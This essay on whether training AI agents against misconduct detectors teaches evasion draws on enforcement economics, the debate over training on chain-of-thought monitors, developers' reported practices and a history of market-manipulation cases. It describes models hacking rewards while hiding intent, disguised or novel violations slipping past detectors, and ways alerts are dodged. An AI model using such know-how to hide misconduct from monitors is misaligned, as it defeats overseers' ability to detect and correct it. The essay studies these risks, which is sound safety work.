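The spammer in this game also knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they show that an attacker can learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them. An agent in training gets similar information from its reward, which falls whenever the detector's score rises.

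Economists had been studying the same problem in people. Gary Becker's theory of law enforcement implied that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine large fines with a small chance of detection. But offenders can influence that chance. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can pay to reduce their risk of detection. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that a heavier penalty discourages violations but also leads those who still commit them to work harder at hiding them.

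In the four-strategy example, adding 1 to *λ* increases the agent's penalty by 0.95 for the known misconduct, but by only 0.10 for the disguise and 0.01 for the novel violation. A heavier penalty never makes misconduct more attractive, but it deters less once the agent has switched to the disguise, and less still once it has switched to the novel violation. Sanchirico adds that avoiding detection itself reduces the gain from breaking the law. An agent that gives up a gain of 5 for a disguise that gains 3 loses 2 in exchange for the lower risk, which is some deterrent.

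One answer is to punish hidden violations more severely than obvious ones. In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Raskolnikov argues that when penalties are equal, rational taxpayers prefer the tricks that are hardest to find, and proposes a tax penalty that rises as detection becomes harder. A developer could raise *λ* for disguised violations that the detector often misses, if some other check eventually catches them, but this does not help with violations that nobody has thought of.

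People do not always switch to another method of evasion when enforcement tightens. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a customs reform in the Philippines. Importers had been avoiding inspection by declaring shipments below an exemption limit of $5,000, which the government cut to $500 in 1990. The inspections covered only some countries of origin, so Yang compared imports from those countries with imports from the rest. Importers used the exemption less but sent more goods through duty-free export zones, and the data were consistent with no change in total duty avoidance. Yang also notes that most earlier studies of crime had found little or no displacement. Importers switched more where tariffs and import volumes were higher. Yang explains this by the fixed cost of setting up a new method, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake.

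The evidence from a tax programme in Ecuador is similarly mixed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that most firms did nothing when the tax authority told them their declared revenue was too low. The firms that did respond declared more revenue, but raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar. The authority was less able to check costs, so it collected little more tax.

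### Why a gap may go unused

Training has a counterpart to Yang's fixed costs, because an agent must come across a violation that earns reward and escapes the detector before it can learn to repeat it. If a violation takes ten particular actions in a row, and the agent picks each of them one time in ten, it will happen by chance once in ten billion attempts. The agent can find it much sooner if the intermediate steps are also rewarded.

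The penalty may itself guide the agent towards behaviour the detector misses. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* makes a similar point about the law, which can give people both "incentive and guidance" for evading it. If the developer subtracts a graded score, the agent earns a little more each time its behaviour looks slightly more innocent. If the penalty applies only above a threshold, the agent gains nothing until its score falls below that threshold. Gupta and Joshi regard an error as exploitable only if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it, and they note that some models are too weak to do so. A more capable successor may therefore learn to exploit a gap that an earlier model could not.

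Misconduct that the detector misses may also gain less than honest trading. If the disguised strategy gained only 0.9 and the novel violation 0.8, honest trading would be the most rewarding strategy once *λ* passed about 4.2, even if the detector never flagged either violation. Dalvi and colleagues make the same point about spammers, who will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

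KL regularisation offers a different kind of protection, by making behaviour that was rare in the reference model expensive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to expect this to help: a measure tends to work on typical behaviour and to fail when optimisation pushes too far beyond it. If the KL term has weight *β*, the policy with the highest regularised reward satisfies

*π*(violation) ÷ *π*(honest) = [*π*₀(violation) ÷ *π*₀(honest)] × exp(*Δ*/*β*)

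where *π* is the trained policy, *π*₀ is the reference model and *Δ* is how much more penalised reward the violation earns. Suppose the reference model commits the novel violation once for every million honest trades. At *λ* = 50 the violation is worth 0.5 more than honest trading. With *β* = 0.1 it becomes about 150 times more common relative to honest trading, which still leaves only one violation for every 6,700 or so honest trades. With *β* = 0.02 violations outnumber honest trades by about 72,000 to one.

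Disguise is harder to prevent in this way if it is closer to what the reference model already does. Suppose the reference model disguises misconduct once for every hundred honest trades. At *λ* = 5, the disguise is worth 1.5 more than honest trading. Disguised misconduct then outnumbers honest trades by about 33,000 to one at a *β* of 0.1, the same value that kept the novel violation rare.

KL regularisation also cannot reliably separate good behaviour from bad. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If it accepts two kinds of answer and only one is correct, the training record is the same whichever one that is, so a correction based on the record alone might suppress the correct answers instead of the wrong ones. They prove that no such correction can guarantee fewer wrong answers without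 a loss of correct ones, and that regularisation has the same limitation. In their experiments, a correction based on auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness reduced the wrong answers and increased the correct ones.

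## The case for keeping detectors out of training

A developer can avoid rewarding evasion by keeping the detector's score out of training. The developer then uses the detector only to find problems, and fixes whatever caused them. Suppose it flags a coding model for overwriting the function that runs its tests. The developer reads the flagged answers, blocks write access to that function so that this form of cheating no longer brings a reward, and trains again from an earlier copy of the model. Because training has never rewarded the model for a low detector score, the developer can use the same detector to check the new version.

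This works best when the misconduct exploits a mistake that the developer can correct. Spoofing is harder to fix, because it is profitable as long as other traders respond to the orders they see. A developer could simulate traders who ignore the order book, but the agent would then learn to trade in a market unlike the real one.

### The detector as a test set

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside part of their data as a test set, because a model's performance on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. People who want to keep detectors out of training hope to preserve them for the same purpose.

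Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025 and warned developers who use it that "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that collects arguments on each side, quotes both writers. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.

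Supporters disagree about how much to keep out of training. Zvi would train on a model's final output but never on its reasoning or internal activations. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because doing so rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

Bronson Schoen, commenting on the debate, gives a reason for training only on outputs. A model's internal activations produce its reasoning, which leads to its output. A developer who has trained on outputs can still look for misconduct in the reasoning, and one who has trained on the reasoning can still look in the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage left to check.

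Byrd's detector reads only orders, so Zvi's rule would allow its use in training. Schoen's argument would still require a separate check, such as measuring other traders' losses.

### The case for training on some detectors

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet knows enough to rule the technique out. He recommends it only for research, not for the most advanced models. Some things developers want may be easier to specify from a model's activations than from its behaviour, such as whether it did the right thing for the right reason or only because it detected that it was being watched.

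Nanda also thinks critics apply a double standard. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and few people object when that measure is a rating of the output. Whether measures based on activations are different is an empirical question. It is also unsettled whether interpretability tools make a good test set, since Nanda does not know of a lie detector worth trusting. A developer loses little by training on these tools if they don't reveal much.

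Nanda's argument about robustness resembles the comparison of strategies in the previous section. Training tends to find the easiest way to get a higher reward. The detector therefore has to be very hard to defeat if defeating it is the model's only way to get a high reward, but if honest work is also rewarded, defeating the detector only has to be harder than working honestly.

Nanda is more worried about some methods than others:

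- A developer who penalises the score of a fixed probe can probably train a new probe afterwards and use it to check the model.
- A developer who retrains the probe every 100 steps is likely to end up with a model that no probe can read, although Nanda expects this to suppress the misconduct more effectively.
- A penalty in the reward seems safer than one in the training loss, because the model gets no gradient through the probe.

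One commenter guesses that training on a probe's gradient will probably defeat only that probe, whereas trial and error with a reward may find behaviour that defeats many probes at once. Nanda answers that developers have long scored outputs with reward models, which are much like probes on a model's last layer, and that this does not seem to have done interpretability much harm. Nanda adds that how easily a probe breaks is a question for research.

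Schoen replies that Nanda's test of the evidence favours developers, who will assume a useful technique is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, and calls this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". Nanda answers that some of the evidence in a model's activations can survive when the rest is lost. For example, a model that defeats linear probes may still be readable with non-linear ones.

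*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than Nanda and tentatively favours using some detectors in training. Its author considers current language models mostly well behaved and attributes this partly to training on judges' ratings. This record is only partly reassuring, because the essay also lists faults that one would expect if models had learned to please a judge, including reward hacking, overselling incomplete work and making failures less obvious.

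The essay proposes training on several detectors with different weaknesses and holding others back for evaluation. The aim of using several in training is to make honest work easier than evading them all. As with Byrd's proposed ensemble, this helps only if the detectors, including those held back, miss different cases.

The author suggests that, with enough variety, it might even be acceptable to train on every detector. A commenter objects that the developer would then have no way to tell good behaviour from well-hidden misconduct. The author compares this to raising children, since parents rarely avoid teaching something just so they can test for it later. But parents still see how their children act in situations nobody prepared them for, and a held-back detector gives developers the same kind of evidence.

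The neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the warnings from Yudkowsky and Zvi but sees a possible exception, which he sets out in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. According to the 2026 essay, Byrnes thinks that rewards based on the human brain's own thoughts change what a person wants, while prediction errors change what the person believes. The rewards therefore cannot teach the brain to form beliefs that merely look good. Copying this would mean separating the parts of a neural network that hold beliefs from those that hold desires, which the essay describes as very hard.

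### Retraining until the detector is quiet

Even if the score is never used in training, a developer who retrains or discards every model the detector flags will eventually use one it does not flag. This also selects for models that the detector misses.

The essay retells an example by Matt MacDermott that measures the effect. A developer has a list of training methods, and 90% of them produce misaligned models, which pursue something the developer does not want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. For every 100 training runs, the results would be:

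| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are aligned, up from 10%. If the developer penalises failure during training instead, MacDermott expects the share to stay at about 10%. The example assumes that a slight change to a misaligned model is enough to pass the test, and training would make that change in the 81 models that used to fail.

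Discarding runs that fail cannot do this, because it only chooses among models that the methods would have produced anyway. If a share *q* of runs passes, discarding the rest makes any particular kind of model at most 1/*q* times as common, which is 5.6 times here. It also gives misaligned models almost no advantage over aligned ones, which pass 90% of the time. Even misaligned models that always passed would become only 1.1 times as common relative to aligned ones.

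Counting bits is another way to compare the two. One bit of information can halve the number of possibilities, so singling out one in a million takes about 20 bits. The table gives upper limits on the information the detector can contribute in three invented cases.

| Use of the detector | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Keep or discard a model, 10 times | 10 bits |
| Keep the lowest-scoring of 8 variants, 10 times | 30 bits |
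| Penalise flagged episodes, 1 million episodes with 5% flagged | 286,000 bits |

If a detector flags 5% of episodes, each verdict carries only about 0.29 bits, because most verdicts are predictable. A million verdicts carry at most 286,000 bits, and most of them are redundant. But singling out a one-in-a-million way of disguising misconduct takes only about 20 bits, a tiny fraction of what a penalty applied during training could provide. Using the detector only for ten decisions to keep or discard a model provides at most ten bits, which is too few. Dropping flagged episodes from training has the same upper limit as penalising them, since the detector still judges every episode.

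A gradient can give far more information per example than a reward. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, so a single gradient gives the relative size of every weight. That is enough to work out which way the activations must move to lower the score.

Retraining becomes riskier when each round builds on the last. A developer who trains eight variants, keeps the one with the lowest score and starts the next round from it has applied 21 bits of selection after seven rounds. In principle, this could find the one-in-a-million disguise, provided that some variants are better at evasion and pass the ability on. Beren Millidge, whom the essay quotes, compares the problem to running many statistical tests until one gives the desired result. He suggests examining a model more closely the more rounds of fine-tuning it has had.

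*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers who can detect misalignment can study ways to remove it, by iterating or even training against the detector. Redwood expects this to be more useful the more robust the detector is.

A long series of failures should also make the developer less confident in the model that finally passes. If only 1% of the methods in MacDermott's example produced aligned models, the developer would need about nine runs on average to get a pass, and only 8% of passing models would be aligned. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but successive models from one company share much of their data and code, so they may well share a flaw that the test misses.

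Retraining is safest when the developer finds a specific cause and goes back to a point before it took effect. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes an example from Anthropic. Because of a bug, a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour also taught it to behave badly. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the model had seen the dataset. This fix would have been right whatever score a detector gave afterwards.

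### What AI developers say they do

OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that penalising misconduct in a model's reasoning can teach it to hack its reward while concealing its intent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that the ability to monitor reasoning "may be fragile under different training procedures". In April 2026, the same group's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* called that ability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

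OpenAI does not keep reasoning out of training entirely. In deliberative alignment, one of its safety methods, a model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning about safety rules. A judge then scores its answers during reinforcement learning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that in OpenAI's original paper this judge did not see the reasoning, and that Sam Bowman of Anthropic has described a similar separation there. The essay suggests that the imitation stage is probably harmless, since it gives the model little freedom to learn hidden reasoning. Schoen objects that OpenAI adopted the method without showing that it leaves the reasoning as easy to monitor as before.

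Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a mixture of approaches. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training environments for opportunities to hack the reward and fixed many problems. It missed others, and the model trained on them. Anthropic also monitored episodes during reinforcement learning and used the same tools to filter the examples it gave the model to imitate. Filtering lets the detector influence what the model learns, so this approach does not keep detectors entirely out of training. Anthropic expects most misaligned behaviour to show signs and "be penalized by training or detected by training-time monitoring".

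Anthropic has also accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error affected about 8% of chains of thought for Mythos Preview and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi quotes, put the share of training episodes affected at 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

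In these episodes, a grader that sees the reasoning may mark an answer down because the reasoning looks suspicious, even though nobody intended it to. If reasoning leaked to the grader in 5.1% of a million episodes, this could happen up to 51,000 times. Zvi reports that Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning.

Developers have disclosed less about training on activations. Nanda would be surprised if a leading company started doing this soon, because it would have to change highly optimised training software for an uncertain gain. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the work would take a few days. Goodfire, an interpretability company, openly argues for using interpretability tools to guide training. It wants developers to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and intervene before the model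 learns the wrong thing. Developers would then be using the tools before any misconduct appeared, but they would still need another way to check that the tools had worked.

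## How manipulators and exchange surveillance have changed since 1934

Financial markets have a long record of how people respond when regulators ban or watch for a particular kind of misconduct. If penalties push people towards violations that nobody is watching for, new methods of manipulation should appear after enforcement closes off old ones. But manipulators may also adopt new methods because trading technology, market structure or the products on an exchange have changed. A new tactic alone is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Better evidence would be a message or testimony explaining why a trader switched methods, or a switch soon after a warning.

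The record is also incomplete, since it contains only the manipulation that somebody caught. Many cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulator's account.

### Stock pools, wash sales and matched orders

A stock pool was a group of investors who combined their money to push up the price of a stock and then sell it to the public. The pool often began by getting an option from the company or a large shareholder to buy shares at a fixed price. Its manager then traded the stock heavily to attract attention.

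Two techniques made the trading look busier than it was. In a wash sale, the same person is both buyer and seller, so the shares don't change owners. In a matched order, one person offers to sell while a partner offers to buy at the same price.

Ferdinand Pecora led a Senate investigation of Wall Street in 1933 and 1934. Novel Investor's *Wall Street Under Oath by Ferdinand Pecora*, a set of notes on his later book, quotes his count of at least 105 New York Stock Exchange stocks that had pools or similar syndicates in 1929.

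Outsiders had little chance of spotting manipulation because the ticker reported prices and volumes but no names, so a wash sale looked the same as a genuine one. The exchange prohibited fictitious trades but tolerated pools, and some of its members took part in them. Senate investigators uncovered the details by obtaining brokers' records and questioning the participants under oath.

Existing law covered some of this conduct. In 1933 a federal court in New York allowed a mail-fraud prosecution over a pool, reasoning that people who read a quoted price may assume it comes from genuine trades. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made the ban explicit. Its current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Manipulation of security prices*, prohibits wash sales and matched orders made to create "a false or misleading appearance of active trading". It also bans trading that moves a price in order to induce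 others to buy or sell.

The pools owed more to market structure than to any wish to escape surveillance, because there was little surveillance at the time. Millions of new investors had entered the market in the 1920s, and many relied on the ticker. The organisers kept their plans secret from the people they hoped to sell to.

### How exchange surveillance works

A modern exchange records every order, change and cancellation, and can reconstruct its order book as it stood at any moment. Software searches these records for patterns known from earlier cases and raises an alert when it finds one. Analysts then look at the trader's other activity, may ask the firm for an explanation, and refer the most serious cases for enforcement.

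Starkweather and Nelken (2019), in *Artificial Intent*, explain that the traditional alerts for spoofing are rules about the direction, size and timing of orders. An invented rule might raise an alert when three things happen:

1. A trader buys or sells.
2. Within one second, the same trader cancels orders on the other side of the book.
3. The cancelled orders are at least five times as large as the trade.

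A spoofer who sells 1,000 shares and immediately cancels buy orders for 20,000 would trigger the alert, but one who cancels only 4,900 or waits two seconds before cancelling would not. The exchange could loosen the limits, but would then get many more false alarms from market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell.

Surveillance has gone through several stages, though exchanges still use the older methods alongside the newer ones.

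| Method | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the ticker | Prices and volumes of completed trades | Who traded, and orders that never traded |
| Alerts with thresholds | One trader's orders on one exchange | Variants just below a threshold, and schemes split between accounts or exchanges |
| Combined order data | Orders from many exchanges and brokers | Related trading in markets outside the data |
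| Machine learning | Resemblance to labelled examples | Tactics with few or no examples |

Combining the data is a large task. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges to build a single record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It covers shares and their options but not futures, which a different agency regulates.

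Machine learning removes the need to write down each threshold. Starkweather and Nelken point out that it can also make an alert harder to explain, and that two copies of the same model may give different results if they were trained on different data.

### Layering at Trillium

Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places several fake orders, often at different prices. In September 2010, FINRA announced sanctions against Trillium Brokerage Services, a New York firm, and eleven of its staff for layering on NASDAQ and NYSE Arca. The traders used fake orders to get a better price for a genuine order on the other side of the book, then cancelled the fake ones.

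FINRA (2010) counted more than 46,000 instances by nine traders, with a total profit of about $575,000, or only about $12.50 per instance. According to Feldman's summary of the settlement, *Trillium Brokerage Services, LLC*, they all took place from November 2006 to January 2007, which works out to an average of about 80 per trader each trading day.

A scheme with such small gains depends on cheap, fast order entry and on victims who react quickly. FINRA found that Trillium was trying to take advantage of other firms' trading algorithms. Technology therefore explains much of this case. Neither FINRA's announcement nor Feldman's summary mentions any attempt to avoid surveillance, or an earlier scheme that the traders had abandoned.

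NASDAQ's surveillance department spotted the conduct and referred it to FINRA, but the sanctions came more than three and a half years after the trading ended. FINRA did not explain in its announcement what first drew the department's attention. It could rely on its existing rules, which banned manipulative devices in general and quotations that weren't genuine. Trillium and its staff settled without admitting or denying the charges.

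### The Dodd-Frank ban and the Coscia case

Manipulation in futures was harder to police because the CFTC generally had to prove that a trader had intentionally caused an artificial price, which is difficult when nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a specific ban on spoofing, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the ...". The ban took effect in July 2011 and doesn't require proof that the order moved the price.

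In 2014 CME, the largest US futures exchange, adopted its own rule, which goes further than the statute. The text, which Starkweather and Nelken reproduce, also prohibits messages meant to mislead other traders or overload the exchange's systems, and orders placed with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading.

Michael Coscia was the first person prosecuted under the ban. In autumn 2011, soon after the ban took effect, he used a program that placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large fake orders on the other. The tactic was like Trillium's but much faster. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) reproduces a chart from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) showing a purchase and a sale, with the fake orders for both, within about six-tenths of a second.

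The program's design was important evidence at the trial. Coscia's programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys, according to the appeal court's 2017 decision. The program cancelled them after a fraction of a second, or sooner if one of them began to fill. On CME, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. The defence disputed that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, but the jury convicted him on all twelve counts.

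Coscia does not seem to have adopted this method to hide from exchanges. The appeal court noted that he accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude futures on one exchange while the program was in use, which would be unlikely if he were trying to blend in. High-speed trading made the method possible, and the record does not show that a ban on another practice led him to it.

Older laws also covered the conduct. Six of the twelve counts were for commodities fraud, which did not depend on the Dodd-Frank definition. The FCA had already fined Coscia in 2013 under the UK's general rules on market abuse, which didn't mention spoofing by name.

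### Sarao, Oystacher and JPMorgan

The CFTC's 2015 complaint against Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index, describes a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the flash crash, the program changed these orders more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. A rule that looked only for large cancellations just after a trade could have missed much of this activity.

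Sarao later commissioned software that used another method to keep the fake orders from trading. It repeatedly changed their size by one contract, which sent them to the back of the queue at their price. This protected Sarao from losses if other traders tried to trade with the fake orders, but it hid nothing from the exchange, which received a record of every change.

CME had questioned Sarao's orders as early as 2009, but US authorities did not charge him until 2015. Liam Vaughan's 2020 book *Flash Crash* traces the case to a day trader who found the pattern in old market data and reported it to the CFTC. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and to wire fraud, a much older offence.

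In 2015 the CFTC alleged that Igor Oystacher had used a different technique. It said he placed large orders close to the best price, waited for others to join them, then cancelled his orders and traded against the people who had joined. He cancelled and traded almost simultaneously by using a standard feature of the trading software, which was meant to prevent wash sales by cancelling any order about to trade with another of the user's own.

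This links an old rule to a new method, but it isn't evidence of evasion. The feature was useful because it was fast, and the CFTC did not allege that Oystacher turned to spoofing because wash sales had become too risky. Exchanges had investigated the trading before the CFTC sued. Oystacher and the firm, 3Red, settled in 2016 for $2.5 million, and a court order required them to accept an independent monitor.

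JPMorgan traders did much of their spoofing by hand. The bank agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury markets between 2008 and 2016. The CFTC found that the bank had failed to stop it despite internal surveillance alerts, questions from CME and the CFTC, and a complaint from one of its own traders. Another trader, John Edmonds, had pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted learning the practice from more senior colleagues.

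New technology therefore explains little of the JPMorgan case. Escape from surveillance also explains little, because the conduct continued in broadly the same form for about five years after the Dodd-Frank ban took effect. A ban gives traders little reason to find another method if they expect to get away with the old one. The fraud charges the bank accepted also relied on law that was in force throughout the period.

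### Manipulation across firms and linked products

The clearest evidence of deliberate evasion comes from a smaller case. In 2015 the SEC accused Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian resident, of organising a network of traders to layer US shares. It said he had them place the fake orders in one account and the genuine orders in another, and spread the accounts among several brokers to avoid detection. Milrud pleaded guilty to conspiracy later that year.

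Neither account would trigger the invented alert rule above, because the account that trades has no large orders to cancel and the one that cancels makes no trade. To detect the scheme, an exchange would have to recognise that the accounts were working together, which is hard when different brokers hold them. Milrud's scheme was still layering, and the general ban on securities fraud covered it, so of the four results of a penalty it was disguise, not displacement.

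Starkweather and Nelken consider whether programs could arrive at something similar on their own. Two trading systems might each learn that it is profitable to carry out together a pattern that surveillance would recognise if one of them did it alone. Nobody would need to plan the evasion, so investigators would find no instructions like Milrud's.

A manipulator can also trade in one product to profit in another. In 2017 the SEC sued Avalon, a foreign trading firm, and its US broker, Lek Securities, over layering and a second scheme, in which Avalon bought and sold shares to move the prices of the related options. Avalon accepted losses on the shares to make larger gains on the options. In 2019 a jury found Avalon liable for both schemes, under laws that long predated the trading.

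The SEC also alleged that Lek had relaxed its controls on layering after Avalon complained about them. If so, Avalon could also deal with surveillance by persuading its broker to weaken it. The link between shares and options made the options scheme possible, but Avalon was layering at the same time, so the case does not show that controls on layering drove it to manipulate options.

### India's order against Jane Street

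In a July 2025 order, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a large US trading firm, of manipulating share indices to profit from options on them. The order's findings are provisional, and Jane Street denies the accusation (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

An index option pays out according to the level of a share index on a set date, the expiry day. In India, trading in these options on expiry days could far exceed trading in the shares that make up the index. SEBI calculated that on 17 January 2024, turnover in options on Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares, was equivalent to 353 times the turnover in those shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and many of them used the level of the index to judge what the options were worth. A trader who could move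 the share prices would also move the index, and could profit from that by trading the options.

SEBI alleges two patterns. On 15 days, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index and lowered the price of options that profit from a fall. It built up a much larger bet on a fall, then sold the shares and futures later in the day. On three other days, it allegedly traded heavily towards the close to push the index in the direction that benefited its options positions. SEBI calls this "extended marking the close".

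SEBI's case centres on how much larger the firm's options position was than its trades in shares and futures. On 10 July 2024 the firm allegedly sold 28 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures near the close, while its options position was equivalent to a 442-billion-rupee bet on a fall. Over all 18 days, it made about 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost about 2 billion on shares and futures. SEBI argues that the losing trades made no economic sense on their own, but they could have made sense as part of a lawful strategy across both markets. The firm has described its trading as index arbitrage, which exploits price differences between related products.

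A spoofing alert would be unlikely to flag any of this, because the alleged scheme did not depend on cancelled orders. The trades were real, and anyone looking at the shares alone would have seen a firm losing money. SEBI began investigating in April 2024 after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of using its secret Indian trading strategy. SEBI then looked for days and products with unusually large profits and examined the trading behind them. It stresses that large profits are not themselves evidence of illegality.

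Jane Street argues that two reviews of its trading found no manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). The National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department each conducted one in late 2024. Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes SEBI's main example of 17 January. The reviewers may have missed a pattern that SEBI's later team recognised, or there may have been no manipulation.

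#### What changed after the warning

Of these cases, SEBI's allegations about May 2025 come closest to a test of how a trader responds to a warning. In February 2025 the exchange wrote to the firm telling it to avoid combining large options positions with trades that could influence the index. SEBI alleges that on 15 May the firm again pushed an index at the close, this time upwards. It says the firm traded heavily in futures but not in shares, "giving an impression of complying with regulatory caution".

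If SEBI is right, the firm disguised the same violation by avoiding shares and using futures. The change was smaller than it sounds, because shares had made up only about 8% of the firm's trading in Bank Nifty's shares and futures on 10 July 2024. Avoiding shares also did not take the firm outside the warning letter, which explicitly mentioned futures. But the switch could have made the firm's influence on the index harder to prove, because an index is calculated from share prices and futures affect it only indirectly, through traders who exploit any gap between the two.

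The firm had also moved from Bank Nifty to the broader Nifty index, but a change in the available products could explain that move more simply. In October 2024, SEBI had limited each exchange to weekly options on one index, and the National Stock Exchange kept Nifty. SEBI infers a motive for the switch to futures from the timing and the pattern of trades, but does not quote a message or a witness explaining the decision.

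Foreign investors in India may not buy and sell the same shares within a day, but Jane Street had an Indian company that could. SEBI also says this company appears to have enabled the group to get around the restriction. If so, the group avoided a trading rule rather than surveillance, and the order doesn't establish why Jane Street set the company up.

SEBI relied on existing regulations, which prohibited, in any product, both creating a misleading appearance of trading and manipulating a benchmark price. This broad wording may help explain why so few of these cases needed a new law. Unlike a surveillance system, which needs a pattern to look for, a legislator can ban a harmful result without knowing how someone will cause it.

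#### The case in late 2026

In July 2025, SEBI barred Jane Street from trading, but it lifted the restriction after the firm deposited the alleged illegal gains of 48.4 billion rupees, about $503 million. The firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had sometimes risen while the firm was selling.

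The tribunal has not yet decided whether there was manipulation. The autumn 2026 hearings concerned the firm's request for more records, including full order logs and the identities of the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI answered that it had already provided the material it relied on, and that the identities were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, and that SEBI described the matter as still under investigation.

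SEBI has told exchanges to watch Jane Street's future trading for any form of manipulation, including the patterns described in the order. In September 2026 it also took action against two much less prominent firms, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats. The New Indian Express, in *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), reports that they allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on smaller, less heavily traded stocks. Surveillance designed around the major indices could miss such a scheme. But smaller stocks also take less money to move, so choosing them does not by itself show that the firms were trying to avoid detection.

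## Does better surveillance reduce manipulation or move it elsewhere?

Individual cases show how some manipulators adapted, but not whether surveillance reduced manipulation overall. To find that out, researchers need a measure that includes undetected manipulation.

Enforcement statistics count only the violations that regulators detect and prosecute, so the number of cases can rise even when misconduct falls. If violations fell from 1,000 to 500 while the share detected and prosecuted rose from 2% to 6%, cases would rise from 20 to 30.

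The CFTC brought about six manipulation cases a year from 2009 to 2017 and 26 the following year, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing* (2018). The article mentions the enforcement division's improved capabilities, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean that manipulation more than quadrupled. Nor does a low count necessarily mean that manipulation was rare. Kluchenek and Kahn, in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*, note that the CFTC brought no cases under the Dodd-Frank spoofing ban in the ban's first eighteen months, yet Coscia and traders at JPMorgan were spoofing during that time.

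### Estimating the manipulation nobody caught

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2012) estimates how much manipulation goes undetected for one offence, trading aggressively at the end of the day to move a stock's closing price. It explains the method with an invented population of 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. Each half contains ten manipulators. Regulators catch nine of the ten with a low IQ but only one of the ten with a high IQ, so counting convictions would give a manipulation rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%.

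But suppose that manipulators are unusually willing to take risks, and that each half contains ten risk-takers. In the low-IQ half, where detection works well, regulators caught nine of the ten. If 90% of the risk-takers in the other half also manipulate, there are nine manipulators there too, and the overall rate is 18%.

The method needs at least one factor that affects whether people manipulate but not whether regulators catch them, or the reverse. For real stocks, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš assumed that unusual price movements at the close affect detection but not the decision to manipulate. This is debatable because manipulators may consider surveillance when deciding how hard to push the price. The results were similar when they dropped the assumption for abnormal returns.

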